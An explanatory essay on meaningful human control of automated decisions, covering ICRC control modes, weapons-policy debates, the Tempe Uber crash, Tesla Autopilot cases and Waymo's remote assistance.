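# Human control of high-stakes algorithmic decisions: cases from transport and other industries, and their lessons for weapons

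## What it means for a person to control a machine's decision

Human control of algorithmic decisions means the powers that people keep over machines whose outputs can do serious harm. Such machines now steer taxis, shut down nuclear reactors, mark suspected bleeding on brain scans, stop benefit payments and score criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Because these decisions can kill, imprison or impoverish someone, people in each field have had to consider which judgements must stay with a human and what that human must be able to do.

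A rule can reserve a decision for an official but give her only ten seconds to make it, a score without reasons and a manager who dislikes disagreement. Her signature counts on paper as a human decision, but this is token review, meaning approval by a person who lacks the time, information or authority to decide otherwise. Much of the theory of human control is an attempt to distinguish real control from token review.

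### Modes of control

In June 2018 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, brought roboticists and computer scientists to Geneva to discuss what lessons from civilian machines might apply to weapons. Its resulting report, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), distinguishes three modes of control.

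Under direct control, a person operates every function all the time, like the driver of an old car with no driver aids. Under shared control, the person and the machine handle different functions. With ordinary cruise control, for example, the car holds the speed while the driver steers. This split is meant to combine human judgement with machine speed and precision, so that each covers some of the other's weaknesses. Under supervisory control, the machine performs the task itself while a person directs it, watches it and can take over. For example, the owner of a robot lawnmower sets the boundary and the hours, checks on it now and then, and stops it if a child runs onto the grass.

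A person supervising a machine has to predict its behavior to judge when to step in, so she needs to be able to predict its surroundings too. Engineers rely on supervisory control in space and deep under the sea because signals take too long for anyone to steer by hand. A city street is much less predictable than either. The ICRC concludes from this that the need for direct control grows with the complexity of the task or setting, especially where a failure could kill.

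A second pair of terms describes the person's place in the machine's cycle of sensing, computing and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine proposes an action but can't carry it out until a person approves. For example, a spelling checker underlines a word and waits for the writer to click before changing it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. Autocorrect, for example, replaces a word as the writer types, and she can undo the change if she notices it. Inattention therefore stops the process when the person is in the loop, but lets the machine's choice stand when she is on the loop.

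The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" are poor guides to how good a person's control is. A clerk who approves every proposal is in the loop but may have less influence on the outcome than an alert supervisor who is only on the loop.

### What a supervisor needs, and how supervision fails

The ICRC sets three conditions for on-the-loop supervision to work. The operator needs continuous situational awareness, meaning a current, correct grasp of what the machine and its surroundings are doing. She also needs enough time to intervene and a means of doing so, such as a communication link or physical controls. These conditions are easy to meet with a lawnmower but hard to meet in a car at 100 kilometres an hour, where a driver who takes five seconds to look up and understand the scene travels about 140 metres before she touches the brake.

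Even where all three conditions hold, supervision fails in ways that researchers on human-machine interaction know well. The first is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, over contrary evidence. For example, a driver might follow the navigation system past a road-closed sign, or change lanes without looking because no warning light came on. A missing warning is probably harder to guard against than a wrong output, since nothing prompts the person to check.

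The second failure is lost awareness, in which the operator understood the situation earlier but no longer does when she has to act. The ICRC gives the example of an aircraft. Switching from autopilot to manual flight can be catastrophic if the pilot's understanding is out of date, because the aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while the pilot works out what is happening. Over-trust makes lost awareness more likely, because people check a machine less often when they trust it.

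The ICRC also uses the term "moral buffer", taken from the engineer Mary Cummings, for what happens when an operator comes to treat the machine as a legitimate authority and shifts responsibility onto it. Blame can also shift from the machine to people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by twenty researchers from fields including computer science, psychology and law, warns of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to prevent it.

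Engineers usually give a person control through an override, which is the power to refuse, reverse or stop what the machine decides. Most civilian robots that perform dangerous tasks have one. An override works only if someone uses it in time, so designers add a safe fallback, a state that the machine puts itself in when it cannot continue. The fallback has to suit the machine and its surroundings, because stopping suddenly is safe for a lawnmower but dangerous for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

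A supervisor who sees one case at a time will miss some errors. A radiologist can correct a wrong report on the patient in front of her, but she is unlikely to notice that the software has grown slightly worse over six months, or that it performs worse for one group of patients than another. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight, which catches errors in single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people study results in bulk and can retrain or redesign the system. A third layer, compliance oversight, enforces legal and contractual duties.

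### Reliable is not the same as predictable

Reliability is how consistently a system functions as intended, and people often defend a machine on this basis by pointing out how rarely it breaks down. Predictability is a different property, which concerns whether a person can know what the system will do in a particular circumstance. The ICRC distinguishes between predictability in a narrow sense, which means knowing the process by which the system works, and in a broad sense, which means knowing the outcome that will result.

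The ICRC gives the example of the anti-personnel landmine. A mine may be highly reliable, detonating every time something of a certain weight presses on it. It is also predictable in the narrow sense, because its mechanism is simple. But the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it or when, so in the broad sense it is highly unpredictable. A treaty banned such mines in 1997, after they had severely harmed civilians.

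So a low failure rate does not show whether anyone controls a machine. A mine that never malfunctions is no more under control than one that sometimes does. Part of the problem lies outside the device, because it applies a fixed rule in surroundings that can vary. A system that behaves predictably in one place may stop doing so when its owner moves it or when the place changes. Much of the control over a machine therefore comes from operating limits, meaning the places, conditions, tasks and times within which it may act on its own, because these restrict the situations it can encounter.

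Machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples, also reduces the narrow kind of predictability. A landmine works by a process that is easy to understand, but the user of a learned system often cannot find out how it reached a result.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase now central to much of this debate began in an argument about weapons. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch's *Case Against Killer Robots* reported predictions that such weapons could exist within 20 to 30 years, and noted that military officials were promising only "some level of supervision" by humans.

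Lord Astor of Hever, a British minister, told parliament in March 2013 that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described it as "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors, and had argued that the second could be lawful if the system properly assessed the legal rules. *Killer Robots*, an April 2013 paper by the British campaign group Article 36, criticised this inconsistency. It argued that a person always sets some parameters, even for a fully autonomous weapon, so a promise of "human control" alone rules out almost nothing. The group asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, which would require at least adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects; a positive human action to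 start the attack; and accountability for those who assess the information and carry out the attack.

The idea of meaningful human control caught on quickly. In their 2016 briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes trace it to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses "fire" at a computer's prompt, without understanding what is happening, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that the word "meaningful" is mainly a placeholder for content that governments have yet to agree on.

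Because the phrase "meaningful human control" was left open, people used it to mean different things. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), observed that the phrase was spreading without the words "over individual attacks". Some people meant control over a weapon system, and others meant control over its critical functions. Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) called for informed, conscious decisions and enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful. It also called for a tested design and proper training, which operators cannot provide for themselves. Governments have still not settled the matter. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a review conference in Geneva that November agreed only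 to continue work for another two years.

### Tracking and tracing

The fullest attempt to define "meaningful human control" is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. They build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 account of when people are responsible for their own actions. In that account, the mental process behind an action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see excellent reason to run into the street and help a stranger but be unable to move, so her process fails the first condition. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons but fail the second condition, because the process came from somebody else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and they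 apply both conditions to the people and machine together.

They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They test this by asking what the system would do if the circumstances were different, an idea they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. One of their illustrations is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error but turned out to be relying on the background. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

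The second condition, tracing, requires at least one of the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold her to account for it. She need not be present when the harm occurs. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we still trace his responsibility back to his decision to start drinking when he knew he would drive.

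Assisted cruise control, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention in passing, is a simple illustration of both conditions. Suppose that a car's software keeps a safe distance from other cars but does not recognise bicycles. The driver wants to get home without hurting anyone, and traffic law also requires him to drive safely. On a motorway closed to cyclists, the system tracks those reasons because it brakes when the car in front does. On a town street it fails to track them, because it does not slow down for a cyclist even though the reason to do so is just as strong. The manufacturer could fix this with better software. A city could also fix it with separate lanes, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest. Whether the system is under meaningful human control can therefore depend on the road where it is used.

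This case fails the tracing condition because no single person both understands the software's limits and accepts responsibility for what the car does. The engineer knows that the software cannot detect bicycles, but she assumes that drivers will look out for them and does not consider herself responsible for a collision. The driver accepts responsibility for whatever his car does, but he believes it brakes for everybody. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven construct the same situation with programmers and military commanders, none of whom acts in bad faith, and call the result a responsibility gap.

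The formal definition might allow a warning in the owner's manual to close the gap, since it requires only that someone be in a position to understand. But in discussing commanders, they argue that a legal duty to take responsibility is not enough if the people who bear it lack the training to understand the system or do not feel that its actions are theirs, which suggests a stricter reading. For drivers, they propose new forms of training and licensing, along with research into whether people can in practice do the supervising that the rules require. The stricter reading seems better, because under the looser one a manufacturer could establish "control" just by adding small print.

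The account has two limits. First, a system can be under human control and still be bad. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions, and is guilty because she meets them. Second, the account leaves open whose reasons count. A car should follow the traffic code rather than one driver's interpretation of it, but in medicine or welfare, people may disagree about whether to follow the reasons of the patient, the professional or the ministry.

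The philosophers meant their conditions to apply to civilian machines too because, they argued, transport accidents, medical practice and the abuse of personal data can affect lives as much as military operations do. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, examines the concept in automated driving and robot-assisted surgery and finds that it still gives engineers too little explicit guidance.

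### Is "control" too vague to regulate?

Calvert wants to fix the concept, but others doubt that it belongs in law. *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016), a legal analysis, describes how three governments could endorse the phrase and mean different things by it. One could mean that a person approves each action, another that a person can veto actions, and the third only that a person once wrote the program. Several states had already called the concept "too vague, subjective and unclear".

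Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated vehicles, points out in *Controlling Humans and Machines* (2016) that "control" makes engineers think of sensors and actuators, lawyers of delegated authority, and the public of runaway cars. He grants that the term can be defined precisely, but says readers will still have the other meanings in mind. In road law, for example, two international treaties require drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times, and states disagreed over whether automated driving was compatible with that. An amendment to one treaty in effect accepted that a driver who can override the system or switch it off is still able to control the car. But a driver can be able to control a car without actually controlling it, for instance while reading a novel with the switch within reach.

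The car industry already uses the solution Smith prefers. Its standard levels of driving automation avoid the word "control" and specify what the human driver and the driving system each do at each level. Smith also worries that a principle that prizes human discretion may block machines that usefully restrain people, such as speed limiters and alcohol locks. Defenders of human control tend to overlook this problem. In theory, a person and a machine could each hold a veto.

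Crootof replies that imprecision can be a strength. The law of war already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Both rules are vague, but they exclude the extremes, leave room for honest disagreement in between, and become more specific as states apply them to new technology. Her one condition is that nobody may interpret "meaningful human control" in a way that weakens existing protections, for instance by requiring direct human involvement where a more automated weapon would put fewer civilians at risk.

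This answer works well for treaties but less well for machines. Diplomats can wait for practice to fill in a principle, but an engineer may have to decide this month how many seconds of warning a driver gets. Crootof accepts that designers will need much more precision. The objection therefore holds against the word alone, but not once duties are attached to it. Gaube and colleagues offer one way to attach them, defining human oversight as a deliberate activity in which designated people monitor a system and intervene when necessary. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. By that standard, a regulator can find that a reviewer has achieved nothing even if she has a formal role in the decision.

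### Five questions for any case

The requirements of Article 36, the ICRC's conditions for supervision and the idea of tracing overlap considerably. They can be reduced to five questions that apply to a taxi as well as to a courtroom.

1. Who decides? The honest answer is sometimes the machine, or an engineer who chose a threshold two years earlier. It helps to ask what happens if the person on duty does nothing.
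2. With what information? A reviewer who sees only the machine's conclusion has nothing to set against it, and automation bias will do the rest.
3. In how much time? The clock runs from the moment at which a person could first notice a problem to the moment at which nobody can prevent the harm. In a car that may be a second or two. A benefits office may have weeks, though a heavy enough caseload can bring the time for each file down to minutes.
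4. With what power to refuse? This covers the override itself, the authority to use it without being punished for doing so, and a safe fallback for afterwards.
5. Who answers for harm? If the answer is a person who could not have understood the system or stopped it, the institution has found a scapegoat.

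## The Uber crash in Tempe: a person watching a car drive itself

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat behind the wheel as a human on the loop, whose job was to watch the road and take over if something went wrong. She had a working steering wheel and brake pedal, so the main question is whether she had the awareness and time to use them.

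The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators had footage from a camera pointed at Vasquez and the software's records.

### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 44 miles an hour (71 km/h), or 20 metres a second. The road was dry and lit by streetlights. Herzberg was crossing from the left, well away from any crosswalk. The distances below are calculated from the recorded speeds and are within a few metres of the two that the NTSB gives.

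| Seconds before impact | Metres from impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 110 | Vehicle | Radar first detects her |
| 5.2 | 102 | Unknown object | Software predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 | 82 | Vehicle | Same prediction |
| 3.9 | 76 | Vehicle | Software predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 74 to 52 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Prediction alternates too |
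| 2.6 | 50 | Bicycle | Software predicts that she will stay still |
| 2.5 | 48 | Bicycle | Software predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 28 | Unknown object | She is partly in the car's path; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 22 | Bicycle | She is fully in its path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 4 | Bicycle | Delay ends; an alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | 0.3 | Bicycle | Vasquez turns the wheel |

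The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It based its predictions partly on an object's classification and partly on its earlier positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded those positions, so it kept treating her as a new object with no history of moving towards the car's lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. It trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

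Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When a hazard called for very hard or very sudden braking, the software waited a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car made no sound to alert the operator that the delay had begun. After the delay, the car braked if the braking Uber permitted could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. The car therefore withheld its hardest braking when a crash had become unavoidable, even though braking hard could have made the crash less severe.

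During that second the car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres. Police tests on the same road imply that the Volvo could stop from that speed in about 21 metres with its brakes fully applied. But brakes take a moment to reach full force, and Uber had also capped how hard and how suddenly the software could apply them, so removing the delay while keeping those caps would not have prevented the collision.

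Volvo's own emergency braking system might have prevented Herzberg's death. The XC90 came with a system that warns the driver about pedestrians and brakes if the driver does not respond, but Uber had it switch off whenever the self-driving software was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The factory system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. In 17 variations the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 miles an hour. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. However, the British testing organisation Thatcham Research also staged the crash on a closed course, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

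### How long a watching person had

About six seconds before impact, Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there for five seconds while the car travelled about 100 metres. When she looked up, Herzberg was about 18 metres away. Vasquez began to steer almost at the moment of impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

Someone watching the road would probably not have noticed Herzberg as early as the radar did, because the car was still coming out of a bend, where drivers tend to look along their own lane. But 3.9 seconds before impact the car reached the straight, and she was in plain view about 74 metres ahead. The NTSB concludes that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start braking. This estimate looks slightly cautious because it sets aside the full 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop,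 though a braking car covers only about half as much ground in that time as one that holds its speed. The true figure may be most of a second longer.

Vasquez had shown that she could respond to an alarm. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software warned her that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash itself, the alarm sounded only a fifth of a second before impact.

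### Why people watch machines badly

People had known for decades that humans are bad at watching a reliable machine, so the problem was not simply that Uber hired the wrong person. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mostly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave her with whatever they could not work out how to automate. Typically she has to watch the machine and step in when it fails.

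Taking over from a machine is harder than ordinary operation. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual, but her skills have deteriorated because the machine has been doing the work. She also knows less about what is happening than she would if she had been controlling the process herself. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. A driver who looks up from a phone has a second or two to understand the situation.

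People also get worse at watching as time passes. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more after the first half hour. They still caught most of the double steps, so Bainbridge goes too far in inferring that it is "humanly impossible" to watch for unlikely faults for more than half an hour. But catching most faults is not enough when missing one can kill someone.

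Greater reliability makes this worse, because people detect failures less well when failures are rare. Researchers use the term "automation complacency" for poor monitoring of a machine that seldom fails, and the NTSB cites evidence of it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. In Tempe, repeated uneventful trips made the drive seem less worth watching. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the software driving.

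Complacency explains what Vasquez did better than vigilance research does, because it also includes deciding that watching is unnecessary. Her phone was streaming a television show before the car left for the public road, so her attention did not simply fade after half an hour of trying to watch.

*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control, most of them in simulators. The average time from a prompt or hazard to the driver's first response was about 2.7 seconds, in which the Tempe car would have travelled more than 50 metres. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing something else that needed their eyes. They were quicker if they could hear or feel the warning, or if they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, which ordinary drivers rarely get to do.

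An average also hides how slow some drivers are. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people driving a simulator at 70 miles an hour took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when asked to do so in non-urgent conditions. Most would surely have been faster in an emergency, but a designer who wants a person to take over safely has to plan for the slow ones. These times run only to the driver's first action, which may come before she has understood the situation.

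Bainbridge had already argued that the response to failures that unfold within seconds has to be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process. Uber did roughly the reverse when it removed an automatic brake and relied on a person.

### One operator instead of two

Uber had originally put two people in each car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other noted anything unusual on a laptop. In autumn 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. A new tablet had made note-taking simpler, and having one operator per car let the company run more cars. The only person watching the road now sometimes had to look away to use the tablet. The change also removed a colleague who might have spotted Herzberg, or whose presence might have discouraged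 the driver from streaming television at work.

Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake, and could dismiss them for using a phone while driving. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors seldom watched the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Uber still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in late 2017. On the trip that ended in the crash, she looked down towards the console for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads.

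Uber's occasional checks had found eighteen violations, and it should have recognized from them that it had a general problem with attention. After the crash, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and alerts a supervisor. It also removed the one-second delay, let the software brake hard even when that would only soften an impact, and kept Volvo's emergency brake switched on. The radar conflict could be fixed by changing the frequency of Uber's own radar.

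### Who took the blame

The NTSB gives the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. By law the agency leaves blame to the criminal courts. In 2019 prosecutors said they found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

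In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this pattern to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had only limited control over a system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators struggled to understand what was happening because the equipment was confusing.

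If Elish's term means blaming someone who could not have prevented the harm, it does not apply to Vasquez. Uber paid her to watch, trained her for three weeks and told her not to use a phone. No confusing display misled her. She could have stopped the car by braking, and an attentive person would probably have had time to do so. She also told investigators that she had been using the work tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records contradict this.

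But people cannot watch constantly, even when they are paid to, so their employer still has to plan for lapses. Uber could expect some operators to look away, because its own checks had already caught operators doing it. It then made each lapse more dangerous by removing the second operator and disabling the car's factory emergency braking. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but the criminal case left her carrying all of it, and in that sense she did serve as a crumple zone for Uber.

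This also bears on the tracing condition for meaningful human control. Vasquez knew that the software had limits and that intervening was her job, so responsibility can be traced to her. But the search for who is responsible shouldn't stop once one person is found, because here responsibility can also be traced to the managers who decided that one person was enough.

### Cars sold to the public

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. Level 1 helps with either steering or speed and Level 2 with both, but the driver must still watch the road throughout. From Level 3 the software does all the driving within its operating limits. A Level 3 driver may look away but has to take over when the system alerts them. Level 4 doesn't need a person to take over within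 its limits, so a taxi can run with nobody on board. Level 5 is meant to work anywhere.

Uber was aiming for Level 4, but during testing Vasquez's duties were much like those of a Level 2 driver. Millions of ordinary motorists now have similar duties, without a three-week course or a supervisor, and the product names may lead them to think the car needs less attention than it does. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving both require the driver to supervise constantly. Before the Tempe crash, Autopilot had been involved in a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016. The NTSB attributed that crash partly to the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation, and afterward asked six manufacturers to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged.

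Driver monitoring is now common, but drivers can defeat it. In 2026 NBC News found dozens of videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, as the Vietnamese news site Soha recounts in *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật*. Some owners had covered the cabin camera with a folded banknote or worn sunglasses to confuse the eye tracking. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of Congress, objected to the message shown on screen when the car detected drowsiness, which told drivers to stay attentive while using Full Self-Driving. He argued that tired drivers might take it as a suggestion to switch the system on.

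American civil courts can divide fault between a driver and a carmaker, which the criminal case against Vasquez did not do. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in the Florida Keys when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 100 km/h and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver responsible for the rest. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* that Tesla was ordered to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

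Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $129 million. A manufacturers' association argues that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). Benavides's estate and Angulo answer that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The case was still open in November 2026, when Tesla again asked the judges to throw out the verdict and blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

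The main question is whether a manufacturer must design for the inattention its product encourages. McGee was clearly careless, and Tesla told drivers to pay attention. But forty years of research predicts that some drivers will stop watching a car that usually steers itself well, so a warning alone is a weak safeguard. The jury's decision to divide the blame between McGee and Tesla therefore seems reasonable, although the research gives no basis for setting Tesla's share at a third rather than a half.

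The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, can act without waiting for a lawsuit. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's attention checks through a software update, and four months later NHTSA began investigating whether the update was good enough. In October 2025 the agency also opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million cars with Full Self-Driving over traffic violations such as running red lights. It had 58 reports, covering 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to the Chinese motoring site 新浪汽车 (2026), in *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*.

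NHTSA is separately investigating how the system performs in poor visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars, after identifying nine incidents, one of them fatal. Soha describes this as the last step before the agency decides whether to seek a recall. NHTSA is also investigating a fatal crash in which the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving, as Campbell (2026) reports in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*.

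## Driverless taxis: remote assistants and the 2026 United Nations rules

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to watch the road, which was Vasquez's job in Tempe. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest such service in the United States. Its cars operate at Level 4, but people still help them from offices that may be thousands of kilometres away. The industry calls this remote assistance. A person gives the software information or advice while the software keeps driving.

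Neither "in the loop" nor "on the loop" describes a remote assistant well. She is only partly in the loop, because a car may wait for her answer but can also continue without it. She is not on the loop, because she does not watch any particular car and would not notice one going wrong, so she can help only if the software detects that it needs her.

### How a car asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern. Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey adds some detail about the staff. The process works like this:

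1. The software detects something it cannot interpret confidently and sends a question, such as which lane the cones close.
2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free assistant who has the training for that kind of request.
3. The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. She can rewind the video.
4. She answers the question. She can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.
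5. The software checks her answer against the latest sensor data, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
6. The assistant returns to the pool and takes the next request, which may come from another car.

Waymo says that its remote assistants take seconds on average to answer a car's request, and that the software usually resolves the problem before the answer arrives. If a car stops and cannot continue, roadside staff retrieve it.

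The software needs to be able to reject advice because the road can change while the assistant is thinking. In one of Waymo's examples, an assistant suggests a route and the car waits before taking it because a cyclist is about to cross. The car's sensor data is more recent than what the assistant saw, so it makes sense for the software to make the final decision about whether a path is clear.

This design also supports Waymo's argument that its assistants are not drivers, which affects what licences they need and who is responsible for a crash. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, rejects that argument in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026). He says that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe together. His test seems right for public safety, since a mistake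 by either can endanger the same pedestrian.

Full remote driving is a different job, in which a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a video link. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide use it. Tesla allows its staff to drive a robotaxi remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American companies.

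Remote driving is much more sensitive to connection delays than remote assistance is. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the typical one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for the company's American offices and 250 for those abroad. In 250 milliseconds, a car going 30 miles an hour travels more than three metres, so a remote driver would see the road as it was that far back. Her steering command would take about as long to reach the car. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

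Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It does have a tool that lets a specially trained assistant move a stopped car out of a fast lane at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

### Forty-three cars for each assistant

In February 2026 Waymo disclosed that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Uber's test programme had one person for each car. Waymo was providing over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 rides an hour for each assistant on duty.

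If each of the 3,000 cars needed a person for 2.3% of the time, all 70 assistants would be constantly busy. The actual average must be lower, since some assistants have to be free to take new requests, but the share could be higher for cars in use, because some of the fleet is parked or charging at any moment. In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Waymo's rival Cruise, said that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time.

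All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their assistants intervene. Waymo replied that the number of requests is not material, because its cars resolve most of them unaided. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but Waymo could publish how often an assistant's answer changes what a car does. Without a figure like that, outsiders cannot tell how much the cars' safety record depends on the assistants.

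About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. They need a local driving licence, and Waymo trains them on American road rules. Markey's office considers using them an unnecessary risk because the delay is longer and they have not passed an American driving test. Waymo reserves the hardest work, such as dealing with collisions and the police, for a team in the United States. The objection about licences is reasonable, although an assistant at an office in Michigan gave the best-documented wrong answer so far.

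### The Cruise crash and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software wrongly classified the collision as an impact to the side of the car, so the taxi began to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

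Pulling over was the car's safe fallback, and no person had to approve it. It would have been the right response to a flat tyre, but the software did not detect that the woman was under the car. A human driver who had just hit someone would probably have got out to look. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay put after a similar crash.

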